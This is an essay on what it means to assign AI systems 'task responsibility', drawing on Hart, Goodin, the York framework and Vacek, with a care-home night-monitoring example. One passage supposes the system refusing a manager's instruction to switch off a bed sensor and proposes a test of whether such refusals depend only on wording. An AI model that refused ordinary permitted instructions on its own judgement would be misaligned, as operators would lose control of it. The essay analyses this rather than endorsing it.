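# Task responsibility for AI systems: what it means to assign them monitoring, risk evaluation and decision checking

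## The senses of responsibility and where tasks fit

Task responsibility is the part of a role that consists only of assigned jobs, without any moral or legal duty. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* gives the everyday example "It is your responsibility to analyse those blood samples", which describes a laboratory worker's job without blaming her.

People now also describe AI systems as responsible for tasks. A hospital makes a program responsible for monitoring heart rhythms on a ward, a bank has one estimate the risk of a loan, and a software company has one AI system check the decisions of another. The prevailing view in law and philosophy is that these programs cannot owe anyone a duty, pay damages or deserve a reprimand. "Responsible" must therefore mean less for them than it does for a nurse or a loan officer. Anyone who assigns such a task, or later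 judges whether the system did it, needs to know how much of the word's usual meaning still applies.

Ordinary usage does little to separate the senses of responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) studied how people judge humans and AI systems that take part in bail decisions, and found that participants attributed similar levels of causal responsibility, blame and liability to both. Someone who concludes that a system is to blame because it had the job may stop looking for the people who gave it the job.

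### Hart's sea captain

Most accounts start from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose essay "Varieties of Responsibility" appeared in 1967 and again in his 1968 book *Punishment and Responsibility*. Hart told a story about a ship's captain that uses "responsible" in several senses. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He drank throughout his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Some people thought he was insane, but his doctors held that he was responsible for his actions. He insisted that the winter storms were responsible. The courts disagreed and found him responsible for a crime and for the loss of life and property.

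Hart sorted these uses into four senses. Role-responsibility covers the "specific duties" that come with "a distinctive place or office in a social organization", such as the captain's duty to keep his passengers safe. Hart used "role" broadly enough to include being a parent, spouse or host. Causal responsibility means only having caused something, so things can have it as well as people; one of Hart's examples is an icy road that was "responsible" for an accident. Liability-responsibility means being open to punishment or to an order to pay compensation, and in moral contexts it means deserving blame or owing amends. It usually follows from a person's own conduct, though Hart allowed that people sometimes answer for harm they did not cause. Capacity-responsibility, the sense the doctors had in mind, means having the ordinary abilities to understand, to reason and to control one's conduct.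 It is a precondition for the other kinds of responsibility that matter to a court.

In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) follows the philosopher J. R. Lucas in arguing that Hart's scheme gives too much weight to blame. Gardner thinks the ability to explain oneself by offering a justification or an excuse is a more basic kind of responsibility. Suppose A hits B, and B falls and knocks C over. There is normally no point in asking B for his reasons, because he fell as an inanimate object would. If B had knocked C over in anger, it would be fair to ask him why, even if he gave a bad answer.

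An AI system can easily be responsible for an outcome in the way the storms are in the captain's story, by causing it. It is much harder to give an AI system a role like the captain's, because Hart defined roles by their duties.

### Tasks and blame

A distinction from moral philosophy helps with that difficulty. In *Apportioning responsibilities* (1987), Robert Goodin separated task responsibility from blame responsibility, which is the credit or blame people earn for what they have done. The philosopher Kurt Baier drew a similar distinction. Goodin's later chapter *Responsibilities* (1995) explains task responsibility more exactly by contrasting it with duty. Duties require actions, whereas task responsibilities require results. For example, a duty not to lie rules out a kind of act, while a lifeguard is responsible for getting swimmers out of the water alive and is largely free to choose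 how.

Goodin did not think task responsibility could be separated from credit and blame. He put tasks first and derived credit and blame from them, because he thought tasks would not motivate people otherwise. People work at their assignments partly because they can be blamed for failing. Engineers, however, get a program to do its job by building, testing and adjusting it, and blaming the program does not help. Goodin's distinction between the two therefore applies to AI systems more easily than the link he drew between them.

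Philosophers often draw a related distinction based on time. Forward-looking responsibility concerns what someone is supposed to see to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, for example, a parent's responsibility to care for a child and an employee's responsibility to do her job. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what has already happened and who was at fault. One event can raise questions about both. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* discusses a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister dead. An inquiry can ask what responsibility the marksmen and their commanders bear for his death, and what they were supposed to be doing before the shot, which included protecting bystanders and the police themselves.

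The distinction between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility does not quite match the distinction between tasks and blame. For example, an investigator may ask in November which alarms a program was supposed to raise in March. This question is about a past task, and the investigator can answer it completely without blaming anyone.

The bail study distinguishes "responsibility-as-task", where someone has to complete a job, from "responsibility-as-obligation", where someone has to supervise it. With AI systems, the two usually fall to different parties. The program has the task, and a person or institution, the task owner, assigns it and answers for the assignment.

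Removing blame from the concept of responsibility is not enough to make it something a program can hold; a program's task responsibility has to be thinner still. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, defends a responsibility for outcomes that need not be a basis for praise, blame, reward or punishment. He still regards it as a broadly moral concept, and he approaches it by asking how a person ought to conduct herself given her relation to an outcome.

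### What the York framework leaves to AI systems

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), by a group at the University of York, analyses the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution. The occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence such as a collision or an injury. The paper marks a machine's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk, as in "decision*", to distinguish them from a human's.

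Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses in which an actor "is responsible for" an occurrence, adapted from Hart's four. They keep his causal responsibility, role-responsibility and legal liability. They drop capacity, which they take for granted in the humans concerned, and add moral responsibility as a separate sense. They then divide role-responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. In this scheme, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but only people and institutions can have moral or legal duties, moral responsibility or legal liability.

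Two exclusions produce that result, and they rest on different grounds. A moral agent is a being that can have moral duties and deserve blame for breaching them. Philosophers who deny that AI systems are moral agents have pointed to a lack of sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act from reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system does not act voluntarily, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 book chapter, argues that blaming something makes sense only if the blame can affect it, physically or mentally, and that present machines fail this test. Passing the test would not be enough to make a machine morally responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for tipping over a vase.

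A legal person is a human or institution that can hold rights and duties under the law. Companies are legal persons, which is why an injured customer can sue one. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* explains that being liable means being legally answerable for something, and in civil cases liability rules determine who bears the economic loss after an accident. Porter and colleagues say that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons and that most legal scholars want to keep it that way. Saudi Arabia did grant citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017, and the 2025 chapter uses the case to show that moral and legal practices can change. A new statute could make AI systems legal persons, but the argument from voluntariness would still apply because it does not depend on what legislatures and courts decide.

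The York scheme also divides moral responsibility into two parts, attributability and accountability. An occurrence is morally attributable to an actor who caused it voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and it is then fair to ask that actor for reasons. Moral accountability means deserving resentment, blame or a demand for apology. It requires both attributability and a failure to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care and respect. Porter and colleagues connect the senses as follows.

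| Sense of responsibility | Is a necessary condition of |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Legal liability; moral attributability |
| Role-responsibility (legal duty) | Legal liability |
| Role-responsibility (moral duty or moral standard) | Moral accountability |

Tasks do not appear in the table. Legal duties lead towards liability and moral duties towards moral accountability, but a bare task leads to neither. Suppose the program on the hospital ward misses a dangerous heart rhythm and the patient dies. Its omission may well be a cause of the death under the test Porter and colleagues use, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. The missed alarm meets this test if some set of conditions was enough to bring about the death but would not have been enough without it. The program also had the task of raising the alarm, but a negligence claim needs more than a cause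 and a task. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a legal duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The program owed no such duty, although the hospital probably did. A moral complaint against the program fails at an earlier step, because it requires voluntary action.

The conditions in the table are necessary but not sufficient, so showing that a person had a duty does not show that the person is liable or to blame. The conditions also fit negligence better than liability in general. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong, and a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product. Porter and colleagues mention both kinds of case but leave them out of their conditions. Neither would make a program liable, because both require a legal person to be liable.

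A more serious disagreement concerns the split within role-responsibility. The 2025 chapter holds that role-responsibility always involves moral responsibility. A scientist whose duty is to keep a laboratory safe, for example, is open to disapproval if she neglects it. The chapter's examples are parents, teachers and scientists, who are all moral agents before they take up any role, and it defines role-responsibility by duties. On that definition, AI systems have no role-responsibility. The York position requires roles to contain a part that involves no duty, and the case for AI task responsibility depends on that part.

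### A working definition

Together, these accounts give a usable definition. An AI system holds a task responsibility when someone has assigned it a task, it can do the task, and a standard sets what counts as done.

Each condition rules out some cases. A chatbot that happens to flag a dangerous combination of drugs in a text has done something useful, but if nobody assigned it to check prescriptions, staying silent would not have been a failure at that task. A program told to watch for a heart rhythm that its sensors cannot record does not hold the task either, even if its documentation states otherwise. The assignment is at fault, and the task owner has to answer for it. Porter and colleagues also include ability among their criteria for judging whether an assignment is appropriate. The standard makes it possible to judge later whether the program did its task. Anyone with the records can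 check whether it alerted a nurse within thirty seconds of a listed rhythm, but nobody could settle whether it had "kept an eye on the ward".

Computer scientists have reached a similar idea. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) offers definitions meant to be precise enough for software to reason with, in settings where several autonomous programs or vehicles act at once. It defines an agent as accountable for an unfulfilled task if the agent was assigned the task and able to fulfil it. A delivery vehicle that could have met its deadline but missed it must "account for" the failure. The definition makes assignment and ability explicit but leaves the standard implicit. In the example the deadline is the standard, and without one nobody could say that the task was unfulfilled.

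They usefully distinguish being able to bring about a result from being able to prevent its opposite. When two driverless vehicles, red and blue, approach a crossing, neither can guarantee on its own that both will get across safely, because neither controls the other. Together they can guarantee it by going one after the other. If they crash, however, each could have prevented the crash by stopping. A task requires the ability to bring about the result, so it would be a mistake to assign red alone the task of getting both vehicles across. Similarly, a hospital's program can deliver an alert, but keeping patients alive depends on nurses, doctors and the illness, so the hospital should not give the program that task.

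"Accountable" has nearly opposite uses in this literature. For Porter and colleagues, moral accountability means deserving blame. For Yazdanpanah and colleagues, accountability means that an able agent did not deliver what someone had assigned to it. They distinguish this from blameworthiness, which concerns an outcome that the agent knowingly could have avoided, and from sanctionability, which concerns the violation of a norm that carries a penalty. Their "account for" also does not require the ability Gardner describes, to give a justification or an excuse. The delivery vehicle need not explain anything if a log shows the assignment, the vehicle's abilities and the missed deadline.

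The two groups differ in substance over whether machines can be blameworthy. Yazdanpanah and colleagues apply all their terms to machines, including blameworthiness, and think it reasonable for any involved agent with some autonomy to take some degree of responsibility. Porter and colleagues would accept the log of the missed delivery but would not blame the vehicle. Their position is the better policy for anyone who assigns tasks, because a formal definition of "blameworthy" in terms of knowledge and ability does not give the vehicle a will of its own or money to pay with. Both views are compatible with Yazdanpanah and colleagues' point that delegating a task does not necessarily transfer full accountability for it. Delegation also adds a new kind of accountability, for having delegated the task unsuitably, which stays with the task owner when the task goes to an AI system.

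### The responsibility gap

Much of the debate over AI and responsibility concerns a worry that the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises the worry as being that the more complex computer technologies become, and the less people can directly control them, the less we can reasonably hold people responsible for what the technologies do. This follows from the usual conditions of moral responsibility, which are that a person had some control over the outcome, could have foreseen it, and acted freely. A system that learns its behaviour from data can weaken control and foresight for everyone who built or used it, and the system itself does not meet the conditions either. Harm may then occur with nobody to hold responsible for it, a situation known as a responsibility gap.

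A responsibility gap is different from simply not knowing who is responsible. The 2025 chapter gives the example of stepping in chewing gum: whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand but is long gone. The gap is also different from the problem of many hands, where several people are responsible but it is hard to work out how much responsibility each of them bears. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, the doors had been left open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was also flawed. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use "responsibility gap" for something close to this problem, where a group is responsible but each member's share is unclear. In Matthias's sense of the term, there is no share to find. The 2025 chapter denies that autonomous systems necessarily create a gap in this sense, and adds that such a gap would not necessarily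 be a problem.

Giving an AI system a task cannot close the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes, because no one can properly blame the system. But assigning the task is itself an act by a person or institution. Whoever gave the ward program its job could have chosen otherwise, and could have found out beforehand which rhythms it tends to miss.

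## Whether an AI system can hold a task without being a moral or legal agent

The York scheme and the 2025 chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* differ on whether something without duties can have a role-responsibility, and anyone assigning a task to an AI system has to choose between the two positions. If the chapter is right, "the program is responsible for the night checks" is only a loose way of talking about the people who installed it.

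### Children, guide dogs and companies

Daniela Vacek, a philosopher at the Slovak Academy of Sciences, defends the opposite view in her 2025 article "Responsible artificial intelligence?". She distinguishes an indirect reading of "responsible AI", which describes the people who build and operate AI systems, from a direct reading, which ascribes responsibility to the systems themselves. She thinks the direct reading also makes sense if the responsibility is a modest kind of role-responsibility. According to a summary of the article by the consultancy OwnYourAI, her main argument is that roles bring particular duties, and people already accept that children, guide dogs and companies have roles, although they lack full moral agency. On her account, a role-bearer needs only enough autonomy to act in the role, and some AI systems have enough to bear role responsibilities, for example as carers,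 teachers or drivers.

Companies are the weakest of these comparisons. A company can own property and pay damages, and its staff can deliberate on its behalf. Porter and colleagues treat an institution's moral agency as reducible to that of its human members, who act voluntarily, but a program on a hospital ward has no members. Children are a better comparison, but an eight-year-old whose job is to feed the cat can understand why the cat needs food and feel sorry when she forgets. Her parents may have given her the job partly to prepare her for later duties.

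The guide dog is the closest comparison to an AI system. Few people think the dog understands that it owes its owner anything, yet it has a job, and the owner and the trainer can tell whether it does the job well. The philosopher John Sullins, whose argument the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, notes that people often credit the dog as well as the trainer. He counts domesticated dogs as a technology because humans bred them for human purposes. Praise is useful with dogs because they respond to it, and most programs don't. But the comparison shows that something can have a job, and do it well or badly, without understanding that it has a duty.

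That is less than Vacek implies when she speaks of duties, but it is enough for task responsibility. She also does not want to excuse the people involved. *Daniela Vacek*, the ESET Science Award's profile of her as a finalist, quotes her as saying that in AI, humans "remain key and responsible for the outcomes".

### Working out the role of a night-time care assistant

Vacek also gives a procedure for defining an AI system's role. It starts with the responsibilities of a human in that role (R), removes those an AI system cannot meet (Rh), and adds desirable ones that only an AI system can meet or that suit it particularly well (Ra), giving R − Rh + Ra. OwnYourAI illustrates this with a care robot for elderly people. The robot's role leaves out duties that need human empathy or spontaneous moral judgement and adds continuous analysis of health data and automatic emergency alerts.

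Suppose a care home has thirty residents and one assistant on duty at night. The manager wants to install a system with bed sensors, door sensors and a microphone in each room. The table applies the first two steps to some of the assistant's responsibilities.

| The human assistant's responsibility | What the AI system can take on | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Look in on every resident every two hours | Record every two hours whether each resident is in bed | Going in when the record is unclear |
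| Notice falls, and residents who leave the building | Send an alert when a sensor detects either | Going to the resident |
| Turn residents who cannot turn themselves | Send a reminder when a turn is due | Turning them |
| Comfort residents who are frightened or confused | Send an alert when someone calls out | Comforting them |
| Respect residents' privacy | Block access to recordings for anyone not on a list | The duty of respect, and deciding what to record |

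For the third step, the manager could add jobs that no human assistant could do, such as monitoring all thirty rooms at once or comparing each resident's movements with their own over the past month.

The subtraction is harder than the formula suggests, because nearly everything in R is a duty. If AI systems cannot have duties, Rh contains nearly everything and the role is almost empty. The procedure works only if someone first rewrites each duty as a result, which is what Goodin thought a task requires. For example, "Look in on every resident" becomes "record whether each resident is in bed". Each rewriting loses something. A person who looks into a room may also notice that the water jug is empty, without being told to check it. The manager has to decide whether such losses matter.

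The formula also covers only the system's role, so the home still has to find someone for everything in Rh. If it replaces the assistant with the system, nobody will turn the residents. The additions in Ra create work for people too, because an alert is useless unless someone answers it. A job that the system can do may still be undesirable. For example, residents may not want microphones in their bedrooms. Vacek's procedure requires the additions to be desirable but leaves open who decides. In the care home, the manager should decide, as task owner, after asking the residents.

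An ideal carer is the wrong standard for the system. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) examines a "mechanistic" view of agency, which defines an agent by the actions it can take. The paper argues that if people apply this view to ethics, the ideal AI system becomes a simulator of a perfectly ethical human, and no such human exists to copy. The manager needs a standard she can check, such as an alert within one minute of a fall.

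Families will also want explanations. A daughter may ask why nobody came when her father fell at three in the morning. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf accepts that care robots are not moral agents in a human-like sense, but points out that they work where people expect answers. He divides answerability into a subjective dimension, which covers an actor's reasons and justifications, and an objective one, which includes whether others can understand what happened. The night system can help with the objective dimension by keeping a readable record of the fall and the alert. The manager decided that one assistant and a set of sensors were enough, so the manager should justify that decision to the daughter.

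### The thermostat objection

A sceptic might say that "task responsibility" is just a grand name for a function. Someone installs a thermostat to keep a room at 20 degrees, it can do this, and a thermometer shows whether it does. The thermostat therefore meets the conditions of assignment, ability and a standard, yet it seems absurd to call it responsible for anything.

One way to exclude the thermostat is to require some degree of agency, as Vacek does. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a test that could serve this purpose, although he designed it for free will. Under List's test, a system qualifies only if treating it as an agent that chooses between options in the light of its goals explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat fails because a mechanical explanation is simpler than saying it "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses"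 to turn on the heating, and works just as well. List says the same of a chess computer.

If this test decided which systems can hold tasks, it would exclude too many. A heart alarm that compares a patient's pulse with two fixed limits is as easy to explain mechanically as a thermostat, but the hospital still has to know what the alarm's job is and whether the alarm did it. A complicated program would also lose its task if an engineer found a simple mechanical explanation of it, even though nothing on the ward had changed.

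It is better to accept that a thermostat can hold a task and to distinguish tasks from functions. A device's function comes from its design, whereas its task comes from someone's decision to rely on it for a particular job. The bed sensor in the care home has the function of detecting weight, and the manager gives it the task of raising an alarm when the resident in room 12 has been out of bed for ten minutes. An identical sensor next door may have a different task, and one in the storeroom has the same function but no task.

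The distinction matters most after a failure. The sensor may work exactly as its maker intended and still fail at its task because the resident is too light for it to detect. In that case, the maker has no fault to repair, and the manager assigned the wrong sensor. If the sensor is broken, the maker may be responsible. An investigator who asked only whether the sensor worked as designed could miss the manager's mistake.

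The thermostat does have a task, then, but there is rarely any reason to say so. Saying that a system has a task becomes more useful as the system has more latitude in how it reaches a result. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. A night system that has to decide which of three simultaneous alerts to send first has more choice, so assigning its task takes more thought.

People also judge AI differently from simpler devices. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), people divided responsibility between a driver and the car's warning system when the system used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical. This is evidence of how people react to AI, but it does not show that they are right to draw the line there.

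### Whom the duty binds

Another objection is that only something that can respond to reasons can have a duty, because a duty gives whoever has it a reason to act. If the night system cannot respond to reasons, it has no duty to send alerts, and calling it responsible is false. If it can, it seems to be an agent, and the claim that it can be responsible without being one fails.

A norm can bind an agent, and it can set a standard for judging a thing. The objection confuses these two functions. Suppose a regulation requires a fire door to withstand a fire for thirty minutes. The door has no reason to do anything, so the regulation binds the builder who installs it. It also gives inspectors the standard for passing or failing the door. The norm "The system must send an alert within one minute of a fall" works the same way. It binds the task owner, who has to choose a suitable system and act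 if that system doesn't meet the standard, and it sets the standard for judging the system.

*Instrumental Robots* supports the first half of this reply. It points out that many norms already govern how people use instruments, including how much care they must take and what risks they may impose on others. Someone who pursues a goal with an unpredictable machine that puts an innocent person at severe risk is responsible if the harm occurs. The paper offers this as an alternative to the philosopher Sven Nyholm's account of people and robots as collaborators in a relationship similar to that between an adult and a child. The instruments the paper discusses are themselves agents, so its argument does not depend on the machine being as simple as a fire door.

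The reply gives up the claim that AI systems have duties, which Vacek's account of roles seems to include, and keeps only the claim that they have jobs with standards. It also makes the other half of the dilemma less of a problem, because something can be an agent without being a moral agent. *Beyond Personhood* accepts that AI systems may reasonably count as agents in the mechanistic sense. It denies that they are moral agents, because a moral agent must be something one can hold responsible, and AI systems do not meet that condition. A night system that changes its plan when a corridor is blocked may be responding to reasons in some minimal sense, but that does not mean it owes the residents anything.

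### Whether to keep the word

Other critics think the word "responsibility" does more harm than good in discussions of AI. It combines questions about causes, jobs, foresight, blame and compensation, which can make a situation look mysterious even though each question has its own answer. On this view, even the responsibility gap appears only because people overlook the details. These critics would replace the word with more exact terms.

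The academic debate gives this critic some support. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* observes that people writing about responsibility gaps mean different things by "responsibility". Some mean deserving punishment, while others mean having an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha, 2021) gives some evidence about the public's views. It reports two online experiments on bail decisions, each with about 200 US participants. The 100 cases came from records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts had used a program called COMPAS to score each defendant's risk of reoffending. Scores from 1 to 5 became "grant bail" and scores from 6 to 10 became "deny bail". Each participant read eight short case descriptions, four involving an AI program and four a human judge, which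 included the outcome and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. In one experiment, the AI program or human judge advised another judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, the AI program or human judge made the decision.

Participants then rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −3 to 3. The statement about responsibility as a task was either "It is the AI program's task to prevent further offenses" or a version about protecting the defendant's rights. For humans, "human judge" or "human advisor" replaced "AI program". Other statements covered authority, skills, supervision, causation, blame and compensation. The table shows how many points higher participants rated humans than AI programs.

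| Sense of responsibility | Advisors | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Having the necessary skills | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Obligation to supervise | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Cause | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Blame | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Liability to compensate | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |

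Lima and colleagues attribute the lower task ratings to the lower ratings for authority and skills. If people doubt that a program is in charge of a decision or competent to make it, they are less willing to say that the decision is its job. This fits the requirement that a task holder be able to do the task. However, the task ratings differed by only about a third of a point on a scale that spans six points. The wording of the task made at least as much difference. Decision-makers scored 0.69 points higher on the task item when it mentioned protecting rights than when it mentioned preventing offences, and advisors scored 0.35 points higher. The researchers point out that preventing offences is a poor description of a bail judge's task, since much depends on the police and the defendant.

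Their explanation for the similar blame ratings is less convincing. They appeal to a psychological model in which people consider blame only after deciding that an agent caused the harm. Participants saw AI programs and humans as about equally causal, so, on this explanation, they blamed the two about equally. But in the same model, if the harm was unintentional, people then ask whether the agent should have prevented it and was able to. Participants had rated the AI programs lower on both obligation and skills, so these later steps would predict less blame for them. Blame ratings were also low for both humans and AI programs, which may have left little room for a difference to appear.

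The experiments recorded opinions from before chat-based language models came into wide use, and the participants were younger and more liberal than the US population. The experiments cannot settle whether an AI system has a task. But participants distinguished the senses of responsibility when they saw them in separate statements. Ratings for task, authority, skills and obligation tended to rise and fall together, while cause, praise, blame and liability formed another group. The critic who wants more exact terms can reasonably cite this result.

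A manager assigning overnight work to an AI system doesn't need the word "responsible". She can name the task, the standard and the owner. But doctors, managers and reporters will go on saying that programs are responsible for things, and someone has to be able to tell them what is true in those claims. The term "task responsibility" is useful for that because it describes the assigned job without implying that the system can be blamed.

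### AI as an extension of human agency

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, prefer not to think of AI systems as occupying roles. They write about public administration, where officials ultimately get their authority from elected representatives and must answer to them. They compare AI to the hierarchies and procedures of a government office, which have no moral status of their own but connect the people who work there and amplify what those people can do. On this view, installing an AI system is more like changing how the office works than hiring an official.

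Schmitz and Bryson base their case partly on penalties. An office can hold officials to account because they care about promotion, income and staying out of prison, but an AI system has no comparable stake in its own future. If people nevertheless treat the system as responsible for a decision, the office acquires what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", an arrangement in which responsibility is lost. They insist that ethics sinks come from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution around it, so AI does not make them inevitable and a government can decide differently.

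Schmitz and Bryson also object to counting AI systems as if they were employees. The same model may run in hundreds of offices, so we can't say that a definite number of artificial officials has replaced a definite number of human ones. This also makes it hard to say that "the AI" holds a task. In the care home, the holder has to be the system as installed, including its sensors and settings, since the underlying model may be answering questions about cookery elsewhere at the same moment. If the manager replaces the model or moves the sensors, she should check again whether the system can do the task.

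Their view is right about who answers for the system's work, and it is more compatible with task responsibility than it first appears. They want clear lines of human accountability, and they want staff who work with AI systems to be able to verify that the systems are functioning correctly. Staff cannot do this without knowing what a particular system is supposed to do in their office. The office therefore needs something very like an assigned task with a standard, even if it describes the system as an extension of its staff.

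Describing an AI system as an extension of a person's abilities can also blur the distinction between the system's failure and the person's. Suppose the night assistant is helping one resident when another falls, and the system sends no alert. Saying only that the assistant's extended abilities failed would be misleading, because the system failed at its task, the assistant did nothing wrong, and the manager has to explain why there was no second check. Schmitz and Bryson could accept this, since they allow that AI systems may be "ordinary" agents, meaning active things without moral status.

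### Whether a system can choose not to act

Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because "they cannot choose not to act as they do". Language models now decline some requests, question instructions and suggest alternatives. If the night system refuses an instruction to switch off a bed sensor, it may seem to have done what Porter and colleagues say is impossible.

An AI system's refusal to follow an instruction is, by itself, little evidence that it is a moral agent. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a command to walk forward when a car is coming, but this does not make the dogs moral agents. A model that refuses may likewise be doing just what its training led it to do. One that refused every instruction would have no more choice than one that obeyed them all. The York claim concerns whether the system could have chosen otherwise, which a refusal alone does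 not show.

List offers a more serious challenge. He holds that anything has free will if it acts on goals and representations of the world, if it has alternatives to choose from, and if its goals and representations make the difference to what it does. A competent adult signing a contract normally meets these conditions, while a sleepwalker does not. List sees no reason an AI system could not meet them too, although he does not claim that any current system does.

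List argues that a computer's determinism does not rule out choice, because choice belongs to a different level of description. A computer follows its program, and the complete state of the machine allows only one next step. But if we describe the system only by what it represents and what it aims at, several next actions may be compatible with that description. He thinks the same holds for humans, whose brains may also be deterministic.

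Someone who believes that free choice needs an open future will object that a coarse description may leave several actions open only because it omits the details that determine which one occurs. A forecast that mentions only air pressure leaves both rain and sunshine open, but nobody thinks the weather chooses. List answers that we can explain the weather well without goals or choices, but we cannot explain people that way, and we may not be able to explain a sufficiently complex AI system that way either. His argument is therefore only as strong as the principle that we can infer a thing's capacities from the best explanation of its behaviour.

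His account of control does suggest a test for refusals. A state such as an intention makes the difference to an action if the action would not have happened without it, and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. Suppose the night system refuses to switch off the bed sensor in room 12 because the resident fell yesterday. If the manager deletes the record of the fall from a test copy and repeats the instruction, the system should comply. If she restores the record and rewords the instruction, the system should refuse again. If rewording alone reverses the answer, the recorded fall was not controlling it. List notes that language models may respond inconsistently to different prompts, which critics take as a sign that the models have no stable beliefs.

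Passing such a test would weaken the York argument, at least if "voluntary" means what List means by free will, but the York conclusion could still be true. List considers free will necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because a moral agent must also be capable of moral thought. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will although they largely lack that capacity. His argument also doesn't address the other grounds for denying AI systems moral agency, such as their lack of sentience.

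The manager can assign the night checks without settling any of this. She would want to run the test anyway, because a system whose refusals depend on the wording of an instruction is unreliable whether or not it has free will.

### Proposals that go beyond tasks

Some writers argue that AI systems can have moral agency or responsibility as well as tasks. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who separates moral agency from consciousness. It argues that language models are partial moral agents because they can respond to reasons and adjust their output when given an ethical dilemma. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* goes further and challenges the assumption that AI systems can never be responsible for what they do. Both positions depend on disputed accounts of what moral agency or blame requires. If either is correct, the night system still has its task,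 but the manager may also have to consider whether it is a moral agent or can be blamed.

Legal proposals can avoid much of that dispute, because legislatures can create legal statuses for practical reasons. The European Parliament considered a special status for sophisticated autonomous robots in 2017. "A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood" (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve particular problems. On this view, a society can confer parts of the bundle separately. For example, it could let an AI system enter contracts and face sanctions for breaking them without first deciding whether the system is conscious.

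However, a sanction needs something to act on. A court could seize money that an AI system held in its own name, but if its makers gave it very little, an injured customer would get little. Lima and colleagues report a related worry that companies might use AI systems to shield themselves from liability they deserve. A pragmatic defender can answer that the law could require a minimum fund or insurance. But people would still supply the money, and the customer might be better off claiming against them directly.

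In "Law-Following AI" (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, and that it can do so without making them legal persons with rights. They think that in high-stakes settings such as government, an AI agent should be loyal to the people it works for but refuse to break the law for them. They point out that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, whereas earlier scholars imagined that programmers would have to translate legal rules into code.

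This departs from the York scheme, in which only legal persons can have legal duties. In practice the two may differ less than they seem to, since people would have to build, test and correct the agents to make such duties effective. The legal duty would then set a standard for the AI agent and bind those people to meet it, as the fire regulation sets a standard for the door and binds the builder.

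The proposal would still add a legal duty that limits what the task owner may ask for. A task alone cannot provide this limit, because the owner sets the task's standard and can change it. Suppose the care home's manager tells the night system to delete its record of a missed check before an inspection, which would be illegal. If the system's job is only to keep the records as the manager directs, that job includes deleting the entry, but a law-following system would refuse.

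## Writing the assignment

The task owner sets the standard for a task, so much depends on what they write down. Researchers have proposed several ways to turn a vague wish into a task that a system can be responsible for and that someone can later judge. Most have had little or no testing.

### Four criteria

Porter and colleagues give four criteria for judging whether someone has assigned a role-responsibility appropriately. The task should be clearly stated, suit the context, be achievable with the capabilities and support available, and not conflict with the actor's other tasks or duties. They apply them to people as well as AI systems, and most of their examples are about people.

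An unclear task is hard to perform. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from machine learning: "recognise road signs on UK roads in typical weather and light conditions". The task doesn't specify which conditions are typical, so the engineers don't know what to train the system on and the testers don't know when they have tested enough.

A clear task can still be unsuited to its context. If a system only has to tolerate extreme cold, its designer should be assigned only the work needed to meet that requirement. Porter and colleagues also want the effort to be proportionate to the need, which in safety engineering means concentrating on the most harmful risks.

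Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting a person to take over a self-driving car instantly as an unachievable task. For AI systems, support is as important as capability. In a ship collision that Porter and colleagues invented to test their framework, a crewless vessel has to recognise obstacles, but salt covers its camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. Whoever assigns the system that task therefore also has to assign someone to clean the cameras.

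As an example of conflict, they describe an engineer who has to deliver a product on time but can't make it acceptably safe by then. An AI system's task can conflict only with its other tasks or with people's duties. For example, the care home manager's order to delete a record before an inspection conflicts with the home's legal duties.

Porter and colleagues treat these as features of a good assignment, and an assignment that lacks one of them is still an assignment. Under the working definition, however, a program does not have task responsibility for a job it cannot do.

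### Jobs that nobody has

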